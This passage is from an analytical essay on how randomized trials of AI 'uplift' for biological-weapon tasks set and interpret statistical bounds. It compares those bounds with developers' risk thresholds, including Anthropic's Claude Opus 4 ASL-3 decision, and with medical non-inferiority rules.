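The bounds so far describe the people who took part in a trial, the tasks they attempted and the models they used. Developers and governments are usually worried about other people, harder tasks and newer models. To apply the bound to those, they need an argument with three steps:

1. Uplift in the trial was probably below the bound.
2. The trial's people, tasks and models represent those of concern.
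3. Uplift of concern is therefore probably below the bound.

The credible interval supports only the claim about uplift in the trial. Whether the trial is representative is a separate judgement, and any doubt about it makes the conclusion less certain. Suppose an analyst accepts the one-sided 95% bound of 2.4 for a new task but is only 70% sure that the trial is representative. If the two judgements are independent, the probability that the uplift of concern is below 2.4 is at least 0.95 × 0.70, or about 67%. It could be higher, since uplift might be low even if the trial is unrepresentative. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

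### How the trial differs from the cases of concern

Participants started with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and several OpenAI models, including o3. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. The estimate is therefore probably too low for later models. However, the safety classifiers were off, so participants may have received more help than the public versions would give. This matters only when estimating uplift from a model with its safeguards working.

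**Skill with AI.** Everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs, but 40% of the LLM arm never uploaded an image, and both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Skilled users would probably gain more, which again makes the estimate too low. But the trial gives little support for a large correction. In cell culture, a one-standard-deviation increase in LLM use multiplied the odds of success by 1.39 (interval 0.71 to 2.73). People with more previous LLM experience seemed, if anything, to gain less from access, with each additional standard deviation of experience multiplying the AI odds ratio by 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16). Both estimates are imprecise, and heavy use may partly reflect people getting stuck.

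**Motivation and outside help.** Active Site paid participants by the hour and did not let them email anyone, post questions on forums, or study the tasks between sessions. A determined person would work harder, but that would raise success both with and without AI, so the effect on the ratio is unclear. Advice from other people could replace some of what an LLM provides, so the trial may overstate uplift for someone with good contacts.

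The trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some tasks, and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one project. Success rates on a complete project would be lower in both arms. The ratio of the AI arm's success rate to the control arm's could rise if AI is especially useful for planning, or fall if the missing parts contain obstacles that AI can't remove.

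The trial's time limit may have inflated the ratio on cell culture. Half the LLM arm had succeeded at this task by about day 31 and half the internet arm by about day 45, and with more time the internet arm might have caught up further. On the harder tasks, the time limit may have hidden some uplift. Few people finished them, but the LLM arm was ahead at most intermediate steps, and more time could have turned that lead into completions.

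Of the 25 people who left or missed too many sessions, 12 were in the internet arm and 13 in the LLM arm. Counting them as failures barely affects the ratio of the two arms' success rates but shrinks the difference between them. In cell culture, leaving them out widens the difference from 13.6 to 17.2 percentage points, and the larger figure is probably the better guide to people who don't give up.

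Four of the 76 people in the internet arm admitted using AI tools occasionally, in at most a quarter of sessions. This pulls the estimate slightly towards no effect. Correcting for it would raise a bound of 2.62 to about 2.7 if they got a quarter of the LLM arm's benefit, or to about 2.9 if they got all of it (own arithmetic). Others may have used AI without admitting it, although the trial blocked AI tools on its devices and network.

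Participants also knew which arm they were in. People in the internet arm became more convinced during the trial that an LLM would have helped them. If that discouraged them, the trial overstates uplift.

### What people who run these trials report

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Two of the paper's authors also worked on the Active Site trial, so the interviews are not an independent check on that trial. The interviews may also miss problems that developers encounter, because only one interviewee worked at an AI company.

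The interviewees' most distinctive worry was that models could change during a study. One, working on a cybersecurity trial, said that a model had begun refusing more requests while keeping the same name, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. If everyone in the LLM arm receives an update at the same time, the comparison with the internet arm remains fair, but the result is for a product that changed during the trial. If only some people receive it, participants in the same arm are getting different interventions.

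The proposed remedy is for developers to guarantee access to a fixed version of the model for the length of a study. This makes the result easier to interpret, but the bound then applies to a model that may be obsolete by publication.

The baseline also shifts as companies build AI into search engines and other everyday software, which makes an internet arm without AI harder to enforce and less like ordinary life. Researchers could instead compare a new model with the AI tools people already have, but one interviewee warned of a "boiling frog" problem, where small changes in the reference point hide a large total change. For example, if each of six successive models raises success by a factor of 1.2 over the one before, each increase looks modest, but the total increase is about threefold. Paskov and colleagues report support for shared conventions on which comparison to use. A fixed no-AI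 baseline is still more informative about total risk, even if it becomes artificial.

Participants' skill with AI causes a similar problem. One interviewee said that a complete beginner might get little from a model today but succeed with the same model after six months of practice. Another complained that researchers often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they would use a released model a few years later. Researchers can measure skill at recruitment, balance it between arms, provide training and adjust for it in the analysis. These steps clarify whose uplift the trial measured, but not how skilled people will become. A longer training period or a group of practised users would be more informative about that.

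To limit AI use in the internet arm, the interviewees suggested restricted devices, separate sessions for the two arms and a chance for participants to admit after the study, without penalty, that they had broken the rules. Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy should rest on several studies with different designs, because a change that makes a trial more realistic often makes its causal estimate less secure.

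### Novices or experts

Some people concerned with biosecurity think novice trials study the wrong group. Someone with laboratory training knows what to ask, can spot a bad answer and can act on a good one. Experts should therefore benefit from a better model before novices do, and a policy triggered only by novice uplift may take effect too late. They also point to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, which had members with graduate training in science.

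Hong and colleagues suggest that a lack of these skills may have held back the novices in their trial. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts also improved more in accuracy than students, although neither gain was statistically significant.

The main reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose there are 1,000 novices for every expert and the same share of each group attempts something harmful. Even if AI raised experts' success rate from 0% to 100%, novices would account for more of the additional successes if their own rate rose by more than 0.1 percentage points. The trial can't exclude a rise of that size, because the one-sided 95% bound for the core sequence was 5.2 points.

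This calculation leaves out differences in how often each group makes an attempt, how much harm a success causes and which group gains first. The objection and the reply are compatible, because experts could gain ability earlier while novices eventually add more risk. The objection is correct that a low bound for novices should not reassure anyone about experts. Experts need a separate bound because they start from a different baseline and need help with different problems.

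METR says the Active Site trial directly tests only one threat model, in which a novice uses AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. It wants researchers to start piloting studies with experts now, though it acknowledges that experts are harder to recruit and that success at novel research is harder to define. Some developers have already run their own trials with experts.

### Putting the doubt into the bound

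An analyst does not have to treat a trial as either representative or useless. A bias term allows for some difference between the trial and the case of concern:

ln(uplift of concern) = ln(uplift in the trial) + δ

Here δ is unknown, with a normal distribution of mean μ and standard deviation σ. A positive μ means that the trial probably understates uplift, and a larger σ means more doubt in both directions. If the posterior for the log ratio has centre m and standard deviation s, and δ is independent of it, the new upper bound is

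e^(m + μ + z√(s² + σ²))

where z is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound and 1.96 for a 97.5% bound. For the published new-task posterior, m is 0.33 and s is 0.32. Adding a bias with μ = 0 and σ = 0.4 increases the standard deviation to 0.51 and the 97.5% bound from 2.62 to about 3.8.

| Bias term (own arithmetic from the new-task posterior) | One-sided 95% upper bound | One-sided 97.5% upper bound | Probability of a ratio above 2 |
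|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 2.6 | 13% |
| No shift, σ = 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 17% |
| No shift, σ = 0.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 24% |
| No shift, σ = 0.8 | 5.8 | 7.6 | 34% |
| Shift of 1.5 times, σ = 0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 53% |

With no shift, the median stays at 1.39, which is reasonable only if the trial is as likely to overstate uplift as to understate it. For newer models and better users, the trial seems more likely to understate it. A shift of 1.5 times greatly changes the probability of a doubling, so the direction of the bias needs as much attention as its size.

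This approach is well established in medicine. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* suggests adding a bias parameter when evidence comes from a different place, time or population. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a model by Spiegelhalter and Best that separates internal bias, caused by flaws in a study, from external bias, caused by differences between the study and the question of interest. They assume that randomised trials have no internal bias. Even if an uplift trial had no internal bias, random assignment would not remove its external bias.

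The trial's own results can't supply μ and σ. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* makes the same point about errors in measurement, where researchers usually take the bias parameters from outside sources such as validation studies. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, offer a procedure for when such evidence is missing:

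1. Define the target question, including the people, intervention, comparison and outcome.
2. Describe an idealised version of the study, with the same aims but no internal flaws.
3. List internal biases by comparing the real study with the idealised one, and external biases by comparing the idealised study with the target.
4. Ask several assessors for a range for each bias that they think is twice as likely to contain the true value as not.
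5. Convert the ranges to logarithms, take each midpoint as the mean and half the width as the standard deviation, and add up the means and variances.

They ask for a 67% range instead of a 95% range because people judge moderate probabilities better. They also recommend assessing external bias without knowing the study's results, which makes it harder to choose a bias term that produces a convenient bound. On their scale, a bias is "high" if it could change a relative risk by a factor of 0.7 or less. A σ of 0.4 corresponds to a range of 0.67 to 1.49, which is just inside that category.

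The next table applies the arithmetic to the Active Site trial. Each range is for a factor by which the ratio of concern might differ from the trial's ratio. The ranges are illustrative assumptions, not a panel's judgements.

| Source of bias (illustrative) | 67% range | Mean, log scale | Standard deviation, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models | 1.0 to 1.8 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| More skilled users | 0.9 to 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
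| Motivation and outside help | 0.7 to 1.2 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| Simplified tasks and time limit | 0.7 to 1.4 | −0.01 | 0.35 |
| AI use in the internet arm | 1.0 to 1.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.8 to 2.6 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

With this total, the one-sided 95% bound is 6.1 instead of 2.4. None of the individual ranges is extreme, but together they imply an upward shift and more uncertainty than a σ of 0.4. A σ of 0.4 is therefore a fairly optimistic assumption about how well the trial carries over.

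Adding the variances assumes that the biases are independent, but people may learn to use AI better as the models improve. If the biases from newer models and more skilled users had a correlation of 0.5, the bound would rise from 6.1 to 6.6. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* warns that analysing biases one at a time can mislead. Multiple-bias modelling, which the epidemiologist Sander Greenland helped to develop, analyses them together. As *Multiple-bias analysis as a technique to address systematic error* describes it, researchers list the likely biases, assign a distribution to the size of each and draw from those distributions thousands of times. For an uplift trial, they would multiply each draw of the ratio by a draw of every bias, drawing correlated biases jointly.

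Some biases also change with the size of the effect. Turner and colleagues treat a difference in dose this way, multiplying the log ratio instead of adding to it. A better model resembles a higher dose, but an additive term is more sensible here because it lets a new model help with a task on which the old ones were useless. Multiplying the log ratio by 1.5 would raise the 97.5% bound from 2.62 to 4.2, but it would also lower the bottom of the interval from 0.74 to 0.64, implying that if the old models hindered people, better ones would hinder them more.

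Turner and colleagues applied their method to eight studies of a preventive treatment in pregnancy, with four assessors. The combined odds ratio moved from 0.28 to 0.25, and its interval widened from 0.17–0.46 to 0.11–0.56. The evidence for the treatment remained strong even though the variance almost tripled. The most precise study lost the most information. Precision is limited in the same way in an uplift trial, because recruiting more people reduces s but not σ. With σ at 0.4 and no shift, even an infinitely large trial would have a one-sided 95% bound 1.9 times its estimate.

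Leaving out the bias term amounts to setting both μ and σ to zero, which is harder to defend than most of the alternatives. The term can be criticized for letting analysts produce any bound they like, but reporting the bound with and without it lets readers see how much depends on it. Data on bias would help more. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* (Rhodes, Savović and colleagues, 2019) combines expert opinion with evidence on bias from past medical trials. Uplift research has no comparable collection of evidence yet, but repeating the same tasks with newer models or more experienced users would start one.

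### When a bound expires

The Active Site result is evidence about the models that participants used, and as a bound on current models it started to go out of date before the trial ended. METR counted four new frontier models released during the eight weeks, and says the project needed a team of four for over a year. Hong and colleagues published six months after the last session, by which time Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all released newer models.

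Nobody has measured how much wet-lab uplift has grown since then, and scores on written tests can't substitute for that measurement. The most relevant evidence is still the transcript analysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans. They found that 2026 models had fixed some of the earlier models' mistakes, but their analysis can't show how much uplift that adds.

Parry and colleagues' forecasts for repeats of the trial provide one possible growth rate. The median forecast for the LLM arm rises from 7% in 2026 to 11% in 2030, so the ratio would grow by about 12% a year if the baseline stayed the same. The other rates in the table are assumptions. All the calculations start from the one-sided 95% bound of 2.4 in August 2025 and include no other bias.

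| Assumed growth in the risk ratio (own arithmetic) | Time until the bound reaches 3 | Time until it reaches 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12% a year | 25 months | 79 months |
| 50% a year | 7 months | 22 months |
| Doubling every year | 4 months | 13 months |

The bound could therefore stay useful for a few months or several years, depending on a growth rate that nobody knows. Any fixed expiry date would be a guess, so it makes more sense to reconsider the bound whenever a new model fixes errors that held participants back. Researchers can check this at little expense by giving the new model questions recorded in the trial and having experts assess the answers. By that standard, the Active Site bound already no longer holds for 2026 models, at least without a bias term that allows for more uplift.

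METR proposes running in-depth trials about every six months and using their results to check the faster tests that developers run on each release. It accepts that risk may be higher than expected between trials, as long as developers can tighten safeguards afterwards. That works for a model that people can reach only through its developer. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies, so a bound used to justify publication has to allow for later gains in users' skill and for better tools built around the model.

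## The uplift thresholds that developers and governments use

A bound on uplift can settle a decision about safeguards only if someone has decided how much uplift is too much. Most published policies define that limit in words, usually some version of "significant help", rather than as a number. In May 2025, Anthropic published two numerical thresholds for a written planning exercise. An uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 times or more would add significant risk. Anthropic then applied stronger safeguards to a model that had scored 2.53, which is below both thresholds.

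### Thresholds in words

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model crosses CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

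According to the footnotes to CB-2, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates, the specialists might number in the hundreds, the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and the harm is at least comparable to that of COVID-19. None of these details specifies an amount of uplift, so someone still has to judge how good a replacement the model is.

The two thresholds call for different trials. For CB-1, researchers can compare novices with and without AI, as Active Site did. For CB-2, it is more useful to compare teams that have AI with teams that have a specialist. Suppose teams with only the internet scored 20% on some task, teams with AI 40% and teams with a specialist 90%. The uplift would be twofold, but AI would have closed less than a third of the gap between the internet-only teams and the teams with a specialist.

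Fixing the comparison at 2023 avoids the "boiling frog" problem of a shifting baseline, but the thresholds have also changed. In March 2025, Anthropic added one for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, and in May 2026 it revised the novel-weapons threshold to fit the threat better (Anthropic, 2026). It issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. A trial can easily take longer than that, so researchers may plan it against one threshold and report it against another.

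Other developers use similar wording. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework comes closer to a calculation, because its threshold depends on whether a model's help to actors with low or medium resources would add expected harm on a severe scale. Neither company gives a figure for uplift.

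According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. But lawmakers did not set an uplift figure. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm from a single incident, with thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI leaves developers to define their own measurable risk tiers. To compare a trial result with either standard, a developer has to work out for itself how much uplift would produce the relevant level of harm.

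### The Claude Opus 4 decision

Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* described the launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as the first real test of Anthropic's policy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company could not deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic called the stronger set of safeguards AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), and the threshold for needing them was close to today's CB-1. Since October 2024, the policy had also required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below a threshold. Anthropic therefore had to show that Opus 4 was not dangerous enough to need ASL-3, and a lack of evidence that it was dangerous was not sufficient.

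Part of the evidence came from a trial that Anthropic reported in the system card, the safety document it published with the model. Groups of 8 to 10 contracted participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic calls this a controlled trial but doesn't mention random assignment in its account.

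The internet group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 (a smaller model released at the same time) scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic gives the ratios as 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. In an earlier round, it had tested an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose uplift was 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric. These are ratios of rubric scores, so they have the usual problems of such ratios and don't directly measure how often anyone would succeed.

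Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not meet the ASL-3 threshold, but found the Opus 4 result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out ASL-3. It released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards and Sonnet 4 without them.

Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 over three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, though both models still made critical errors. On two long virology tasks that the models attempted on their own, a score below 50% would have ruled out the need for ASL-3, and a score above 80% would have counted as crossing the threshold. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%, and Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, both in the inconclusive range. Opus 4 fell short of the threshold on another test, where it did better than experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons. The threshold was 27 and the previous model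 had managed 18, though Anthropic considered that test unreliable.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI asked whether the evaluations supported Anthropic's decision to adopt the safeguards. Anthropic had called them "precautionary and provisional", and later repeated that it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic science backgrounds. This is a claim about uncertainty, so we should be able to check it against the trial's error margins.

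### What the error margins allow

The system card gives the scores as 25% ± 13% for the internet group, 42% ± 11% for Sonnet 4 and 63% ± 13% for Opus 4. Anthropic doesn't define the "±" where it reports these scores. It could be the standard deviation of individual participants' scores, the standard error of the average, or half the width of a 95% interval. With about nine people in a group, a standard deviation of 13 points means a standard error of 4.3, so the three readings lead to very different bounds.

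The calculations behind the table assume that each group's true average is normally distributed around its score, exclude averages below zero, and divide one average by the other, as in the earlier simulations.

| Meaning of "±" (own arithmetic, nine people per group) | Opus 4: one-sided 95% upper bound | Opus 4: probability of a ratio above 2.8 | Sonnet 4: one-sided 95% upper bound | Sonnet 4: probability of a ratio above 2.8 |
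|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 3.6 | 29% | 2.4 | 1% |
| Half of a 95% interval | 4.6 | 36% | 3.1 | 7% |
| Standard error | 10 | 41% | 6.8 | 21% |

For Opus 4, the conclusion is the same under every reading. The observed ratio of 2.53 is below the acceptable limit of 2.8, but there is at least a 29% chance that the true ratio is above that limit, so Anthropic was right that the trial could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

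The choice does matter for Sonnet 4. If the "±" is a standard deviation, the trial alone is good evidence that the model's uplift is below 2.8. If it is half of a 95% interval, the one-sided 95% bound is 3.1, and a rule requiring the bound to be below the limit would have required the stronger safeguards for Sonnet 4 too. Anthropic also tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one it released. It had other evidence about the model and expected that further testing would not change the decision, but the published figures don't show how much the trial contributed.

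The trial could not have reached the upper limit, the fivefold uplift that Anthropic associated with significant added risk, because the internet group scored 25% and a perfect score with AI would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic gives "raw uplift ≥ 0.8" as an alternative to the fivefold ratio. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible, since the largest possible gain was 75. A fivefold ratio and an 80-point gain both correspond to a perfect score against a baseline of 20%, which suggests that whoever set them expected a weaker internet group. The lower limit of 2.8 times was reachable, since it required a score of 70%, seven points above the Opus 4 group's average.

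Anthropic also reports that every participant's plan contained critical failures. If success means a plan with no critical failures, no group had any successes, and the ratio of success rates is undefined. Zero successes among nine people is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 28% (one-sided 95% limit), so the failure of every participant is less reassuring than it sounds. With groups this small, nearly all of the information comes from the rubric scores.

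Anthropic says that most of its evaluations are designed to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, and that human uplift trials are typical of the harder evaluations that establish that a model has crossed one. In this case it used an uplift trial to help rule out a crossing, which is hard to do because a small trial gives wide bounds. Anthropic added some caution by applying a limit meant for real-world uplift to a written exercise, which doesn't test hands-on skill or access to materials.

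### Trials with experts

Few developers have published trials of this kind. The Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with such a trial (*Human uplift trials*, 2025), although OpenAI had published its GPT-4 trial the year before.

Anthropic's later trials used experts instead of novices, because a model that had already triggered the novice threshold needed testing against the next one. The Claude Opus 4.5 system card lists an "ASL-4 virology uplift trial". ASL-4 then concerned help to moderately resourced state programmes. Biologists with PhDs reportedly scored 1.97 times as high with the model as with the internet alone. In 2026 testing of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 such biologists, the reported scores were 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without.

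The table lists these alongside the 2025 trial. The figures for the two expert trials are second-hand and come without the intervals needed for a bound.

| Model | Who took part | What graders marked | Result | Error margin | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Contracted participants, 8–10 per group | Written acquisition plan | 42% against 25%, ratio 1.70 | ± 11 and ± 13 points, undefined | 2.8 acceptable, 5 significant |
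| Claude Opus 4 | Contracted participants, 8–10 per group | Written acquisition plan | 63% against 25%, ratio 2.53 | ± 13 points for both, undefined | 2.8 acceptable, 5 significant |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Biologists with PhDs | Virology task | Ratio 1.97 | Not quoted | ASL-4, in words |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 33 biologists with PhDs | Virology and biological planning tasks | 0.64 against 0.37, ratio 1.73 (own arithmetic) | Not quoted; reportedly significant | CB-1 and CB-2, in words |

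The ratio falls from 2.53 to 1.97 to 1.73 as the models get newer, but this doesn't show that uplift declined, because the people and the tasks also changed. Experts usually score higher without help, which limits how far the ratio can rise. A group that scores 0.37 without help can't reach 2.8 times that score even with perfect answers. If Anthropic had applied its 2025 limit to the Mythos Preview trial, no result could have crossed it.

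The gain of 27 percentage points for Mythos Preview is large but did not settle the decision. Graders reportedly found no plan fully viable. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the system card, records that Anthropic thought the model had probably crossed CB-1, partly because it could save even experts a lot of time. The notes also record that Anthropic considered the remaining catastrophic risk in that category "very low but not negligible" with safeguards in place. Once a model has crossed the novice threshold, another trial with novices can't change which safeguards the policy calls for, so new evidence matters most for CB-2.

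The published evidence for CB-2 is thinner. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the specialists a team would need. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* argues that this finding depends mostly on the model's failures of judgement and technical guidance in sessions with human testers. Fewer than ten experts may have been involved, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If ten experts each independently judged a model inadequate, up to 26% of all such experts could still disagree, and with three experts the limit rises to 63% (one-sided 95% limits, own arithmetic).

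Developers can also hold back a model for reasons that uplift thresholds don't cover. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so its safety and security measures could keep up with development.

### Deriving a number from tolerable harm

Anthropic attributes the limits of 2.8 and 5 to a "threat analysis" and says it relies on a probabilistic model to translate uplift in an evaluation into real-world uplift. It says it is unsure how well that translation works, and it keeps some of its thresholds and results confidential. The basic calculation isn't secret, though, and extends the earlier formula for extra successes.

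Let N be the number of attempts a year by people who would have access to the model, p₀ their success rate without it, R the risk ratio and H the average harm from a success. The added harm per year is N × p₀ × (R − 1) × H. If society will tolerate at most T of added harm a year, then

R ≤ 1 + T / (N × p₀ × H)

The same limit on the risk difference is T / (N × H), which doesn't involve the baseline.

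In this illustration, the unit of harm is one successful attack, so H is 1, and the assumed tolerable addition is one attack per thousand years. All the inputs in the table are invented.

| Attempts per year | Baseline success rate | Highest tolerable risk ratio | Highest tolerable risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 11 | 0.1 points |
| 1 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1 points |
| 10 | 0.01% | 2 | 0.01 points |
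| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1 | 0.01 points |

A tenfold change in the number of attempts or in the baseline can move the highest tolerable ratio from 11 to 2, or from 2 to 1.1. The limit on the difference varies less, but it is far below any difference a small trial could detect. Active Site's one-sided 95% bound on the core sequence was 5.2 points, more than 50 times the larger of the two limits in the table.

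The formula also shows what a ratio threshold takes for granted. Accepting a ratio of 2.8 means accepting added harm equal to 1.8 times the harm already expected from the same people. That may be fine if the existing risk is negligible and intolerable if it isn't. (Anthropic's 2.8 applies to scores on a written plan, so this reading is only an analogy.)

Two other quantities belong in the calculation, and an uplift trial measures neither of them.

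- **Safeguards.** If safeguards stop 90% of would-be attackers from getting the model's help, the tolerable value of R − 1 is ten times as high, and a limit of 2 becomes 11. A developer deciding whether it needs safeguards should leave this factor out, and test the model with safeguards removed, as Anthropic did.
- **New attempts.** AI may encourage people to try who otherwise would not have. If access raises the number of attempts by half and these people are as capable as the rest, a policy that tolerates twice as many successes can allow a risk ratio of only 1.33.

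Forecasts can be used to set a threshold without estimating attempts directly. In the fivefold scenario that Parry and colleagues gave forecasters, a risk difference of 20 percentage points raised the median forecast probability of a large outbreak by 0.4 points. If the relationship is linear and a government would tolerate an increase of 0.1 points, the threshold would be a risk difference of 5 points, or a twofold ratio at the scenario's 5% baseline. Both assumptions are large. The forecasters may also have taken the imagined result as a sign that AI was more dangerous in general, in which case the extra risk would not all come from the skills the trial measured.

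### Are the inputs too uncertain?

The obvious objection is that nobody knows these inputs to within a factor of ten, so a threshold derived from them looks more precise than it is. Attempts are rare and often secret, and the baseline for a complete attack can't ethically be measured. Experts at a June 2025 meeting described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) similarly said that variable biological data and the hands-on knowledge required for laboratory work make it hard to quantify uplift and set credible baselines. One participant pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and used models from 2022.

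A developer could also manipulate the ratio threshold, raising it from 2 to 11 just by assuming a baseline ten times lower. Outsiders would struggle to prove that assumption wrong.

Defenders of numerical thresholds can reply that a threshold in words depends on the same quantities. Anyone who decides whether a model would "significantly help" novices has some view of how many people might try, how often they would succeed without the model and how much extra harm is acceptable, but a threshold in words leaves that view unstated. Anthropic's practice supports this reply. Its 2025 policy stated the threshold in words, but the company needed the figures 2.8 and 5 to apply it to a trial.

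The reply is a convincing argument for publishing the calculation, but a weaker one for basing the decision on the number alone. If Anthropic had only compared 2.53 with 2.8, Opus 4 would have passed. Instead, the company considered 2.53 too close to 2.8, given the small trial, and other tests had also produced worrying results. Anthropic could make that judgement because its threshold was stated in words, but the same wording would equally have allowed a more convenient judgement.

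A developer could get most of the benefit of both verbal and numerical thresholds by keeping the verbal one and publishing the range of inputs behind any number it uses to apply it. Outsiders could then dispute a particular assumption, such as ten attempts a year, which is easier than disputing the word "significantly". They could also see when the inputs are so uncertain that the tolerable ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 11. In that case a more precise trial would help very little, and the money would be better spent on estimating the baseline or the number of attempts.

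## Deciding whether a bound clears a threshold

Once someone has set an uplift threshold, a trial can support one of three verdicts. With one-sided 95% bounds, they are:

| Verdict | Position of the bounds | Exceedance probability at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift above the threshold ruled out | Upper bound below the threshold | Under 5% |
| Uplift above the threshold shown | Lower bound above the threshold | Over 95% |
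| Undecided | Threshold between the two bounds | 5% to 95% |

The Active Site posterior for a new task has bounds of about 0.8 and 2.4, which leave a threshold of 2 undecided and rule out uplift above 3 or 5. These three thresholds are illustrative because developers rarely publish a figure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, criticises one framework for leaving "material uplift" undefined.

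A trial can find no significant difference and still leave the threshold undecided, so "no significant difference" is not one of the verdicts. Ruling out uplift above a threshold also doesn't mean that AI made no difference, since an interval from 1.2 to 1.8 would rule out a doubling but still show that AI helps.

### Non-inferiority margins in medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they want to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. They run a non-inferiority trial, in which the margin is the largest acceptable disadvantage. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* explains that researchers in such a trial try to reject the hypothesis that the new treatment is worse by at least the margin, rather than the usual hypothesis of no difference. An imprecise trial fails to reject either hypothesis, but in a non-inferiority trial this means the researchers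 have not shown that the new treatment is acceptable.

The closest precedent for uplift is a rule about side effects. In 2007 a meta-analysis raised concerns that the diabetes drug Avandia might cause heart attacks, as Mezher (2020), in *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs*, recounts. The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) then told companies to compare cardiovascular events in people taking a new diabetes drug with those in a control group. What happened next depended on the top of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio:

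| Top of the interval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or higher | More safety data needed before the company applies for approval |
| 1.3 to 1.8 | Approval possible, but generally with a required trial afterwards to get below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | Generally no further cardiovascular trial |

The two stages made the rule practical because companies could collect most of the necessary cardiovascular events after approval. If a drug has no effect on risk, a 90% chance of ruling out a ratio of 1.8 requires about 120 events, while the same chance of ruling out 1.3 requires about 610 (own arithmetic). The corresponding limit for Active Site's new-task ratio is 2.62, which is above 1.8, so a diabetes drug with that result would have needed more data before its maker could apply for approval.

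The FDA added that an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even with an upper limit below 1.8. The lower limit would be about 1.25, so the drug would be clearly harmful but still within the margin. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* also describes how a very precise trial can show that a treatment is worse but technically "noninferior".

By 2020, none of the cardiovascular trials run under the rule had found an increased risk, according to Mezher, and the FDA proposed to replace the rule. These results don't show that the precaution was a mistake or that the burden on companies was excessive, because nobody knew in 2008 how the trials would turn out.

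The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) advises researchers to fix the margin in advance and, for safety questions, to base it on how much added risk is acceptable. If no feasible trial could meet that margin, they should say so rather than choose one they can meet. The draft also warns that flaws in a trial can make two treatments look more alike than they are, which makes a false pass more likely. In an uplift trial, such flaws include secret AI use in the internet arm and participants who barely know how to use the models, so a developer could pass by running a poor trial.

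Medical researchers often do not meet these standards. Cuzick and Sasieni (2022), in *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials*, say that such trials are often poorly reported and misunderstood. A systematic review, *Non-inferiority trials*, found that more than half of articles gave no justification for their margin. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* found that seven of 16 articles claimed non-inferiority after a test for a difference was not significant. A developer makes the same mistake if it cites a trial that found no significant uplift as proof of safety.

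### Who bears the burden of proof

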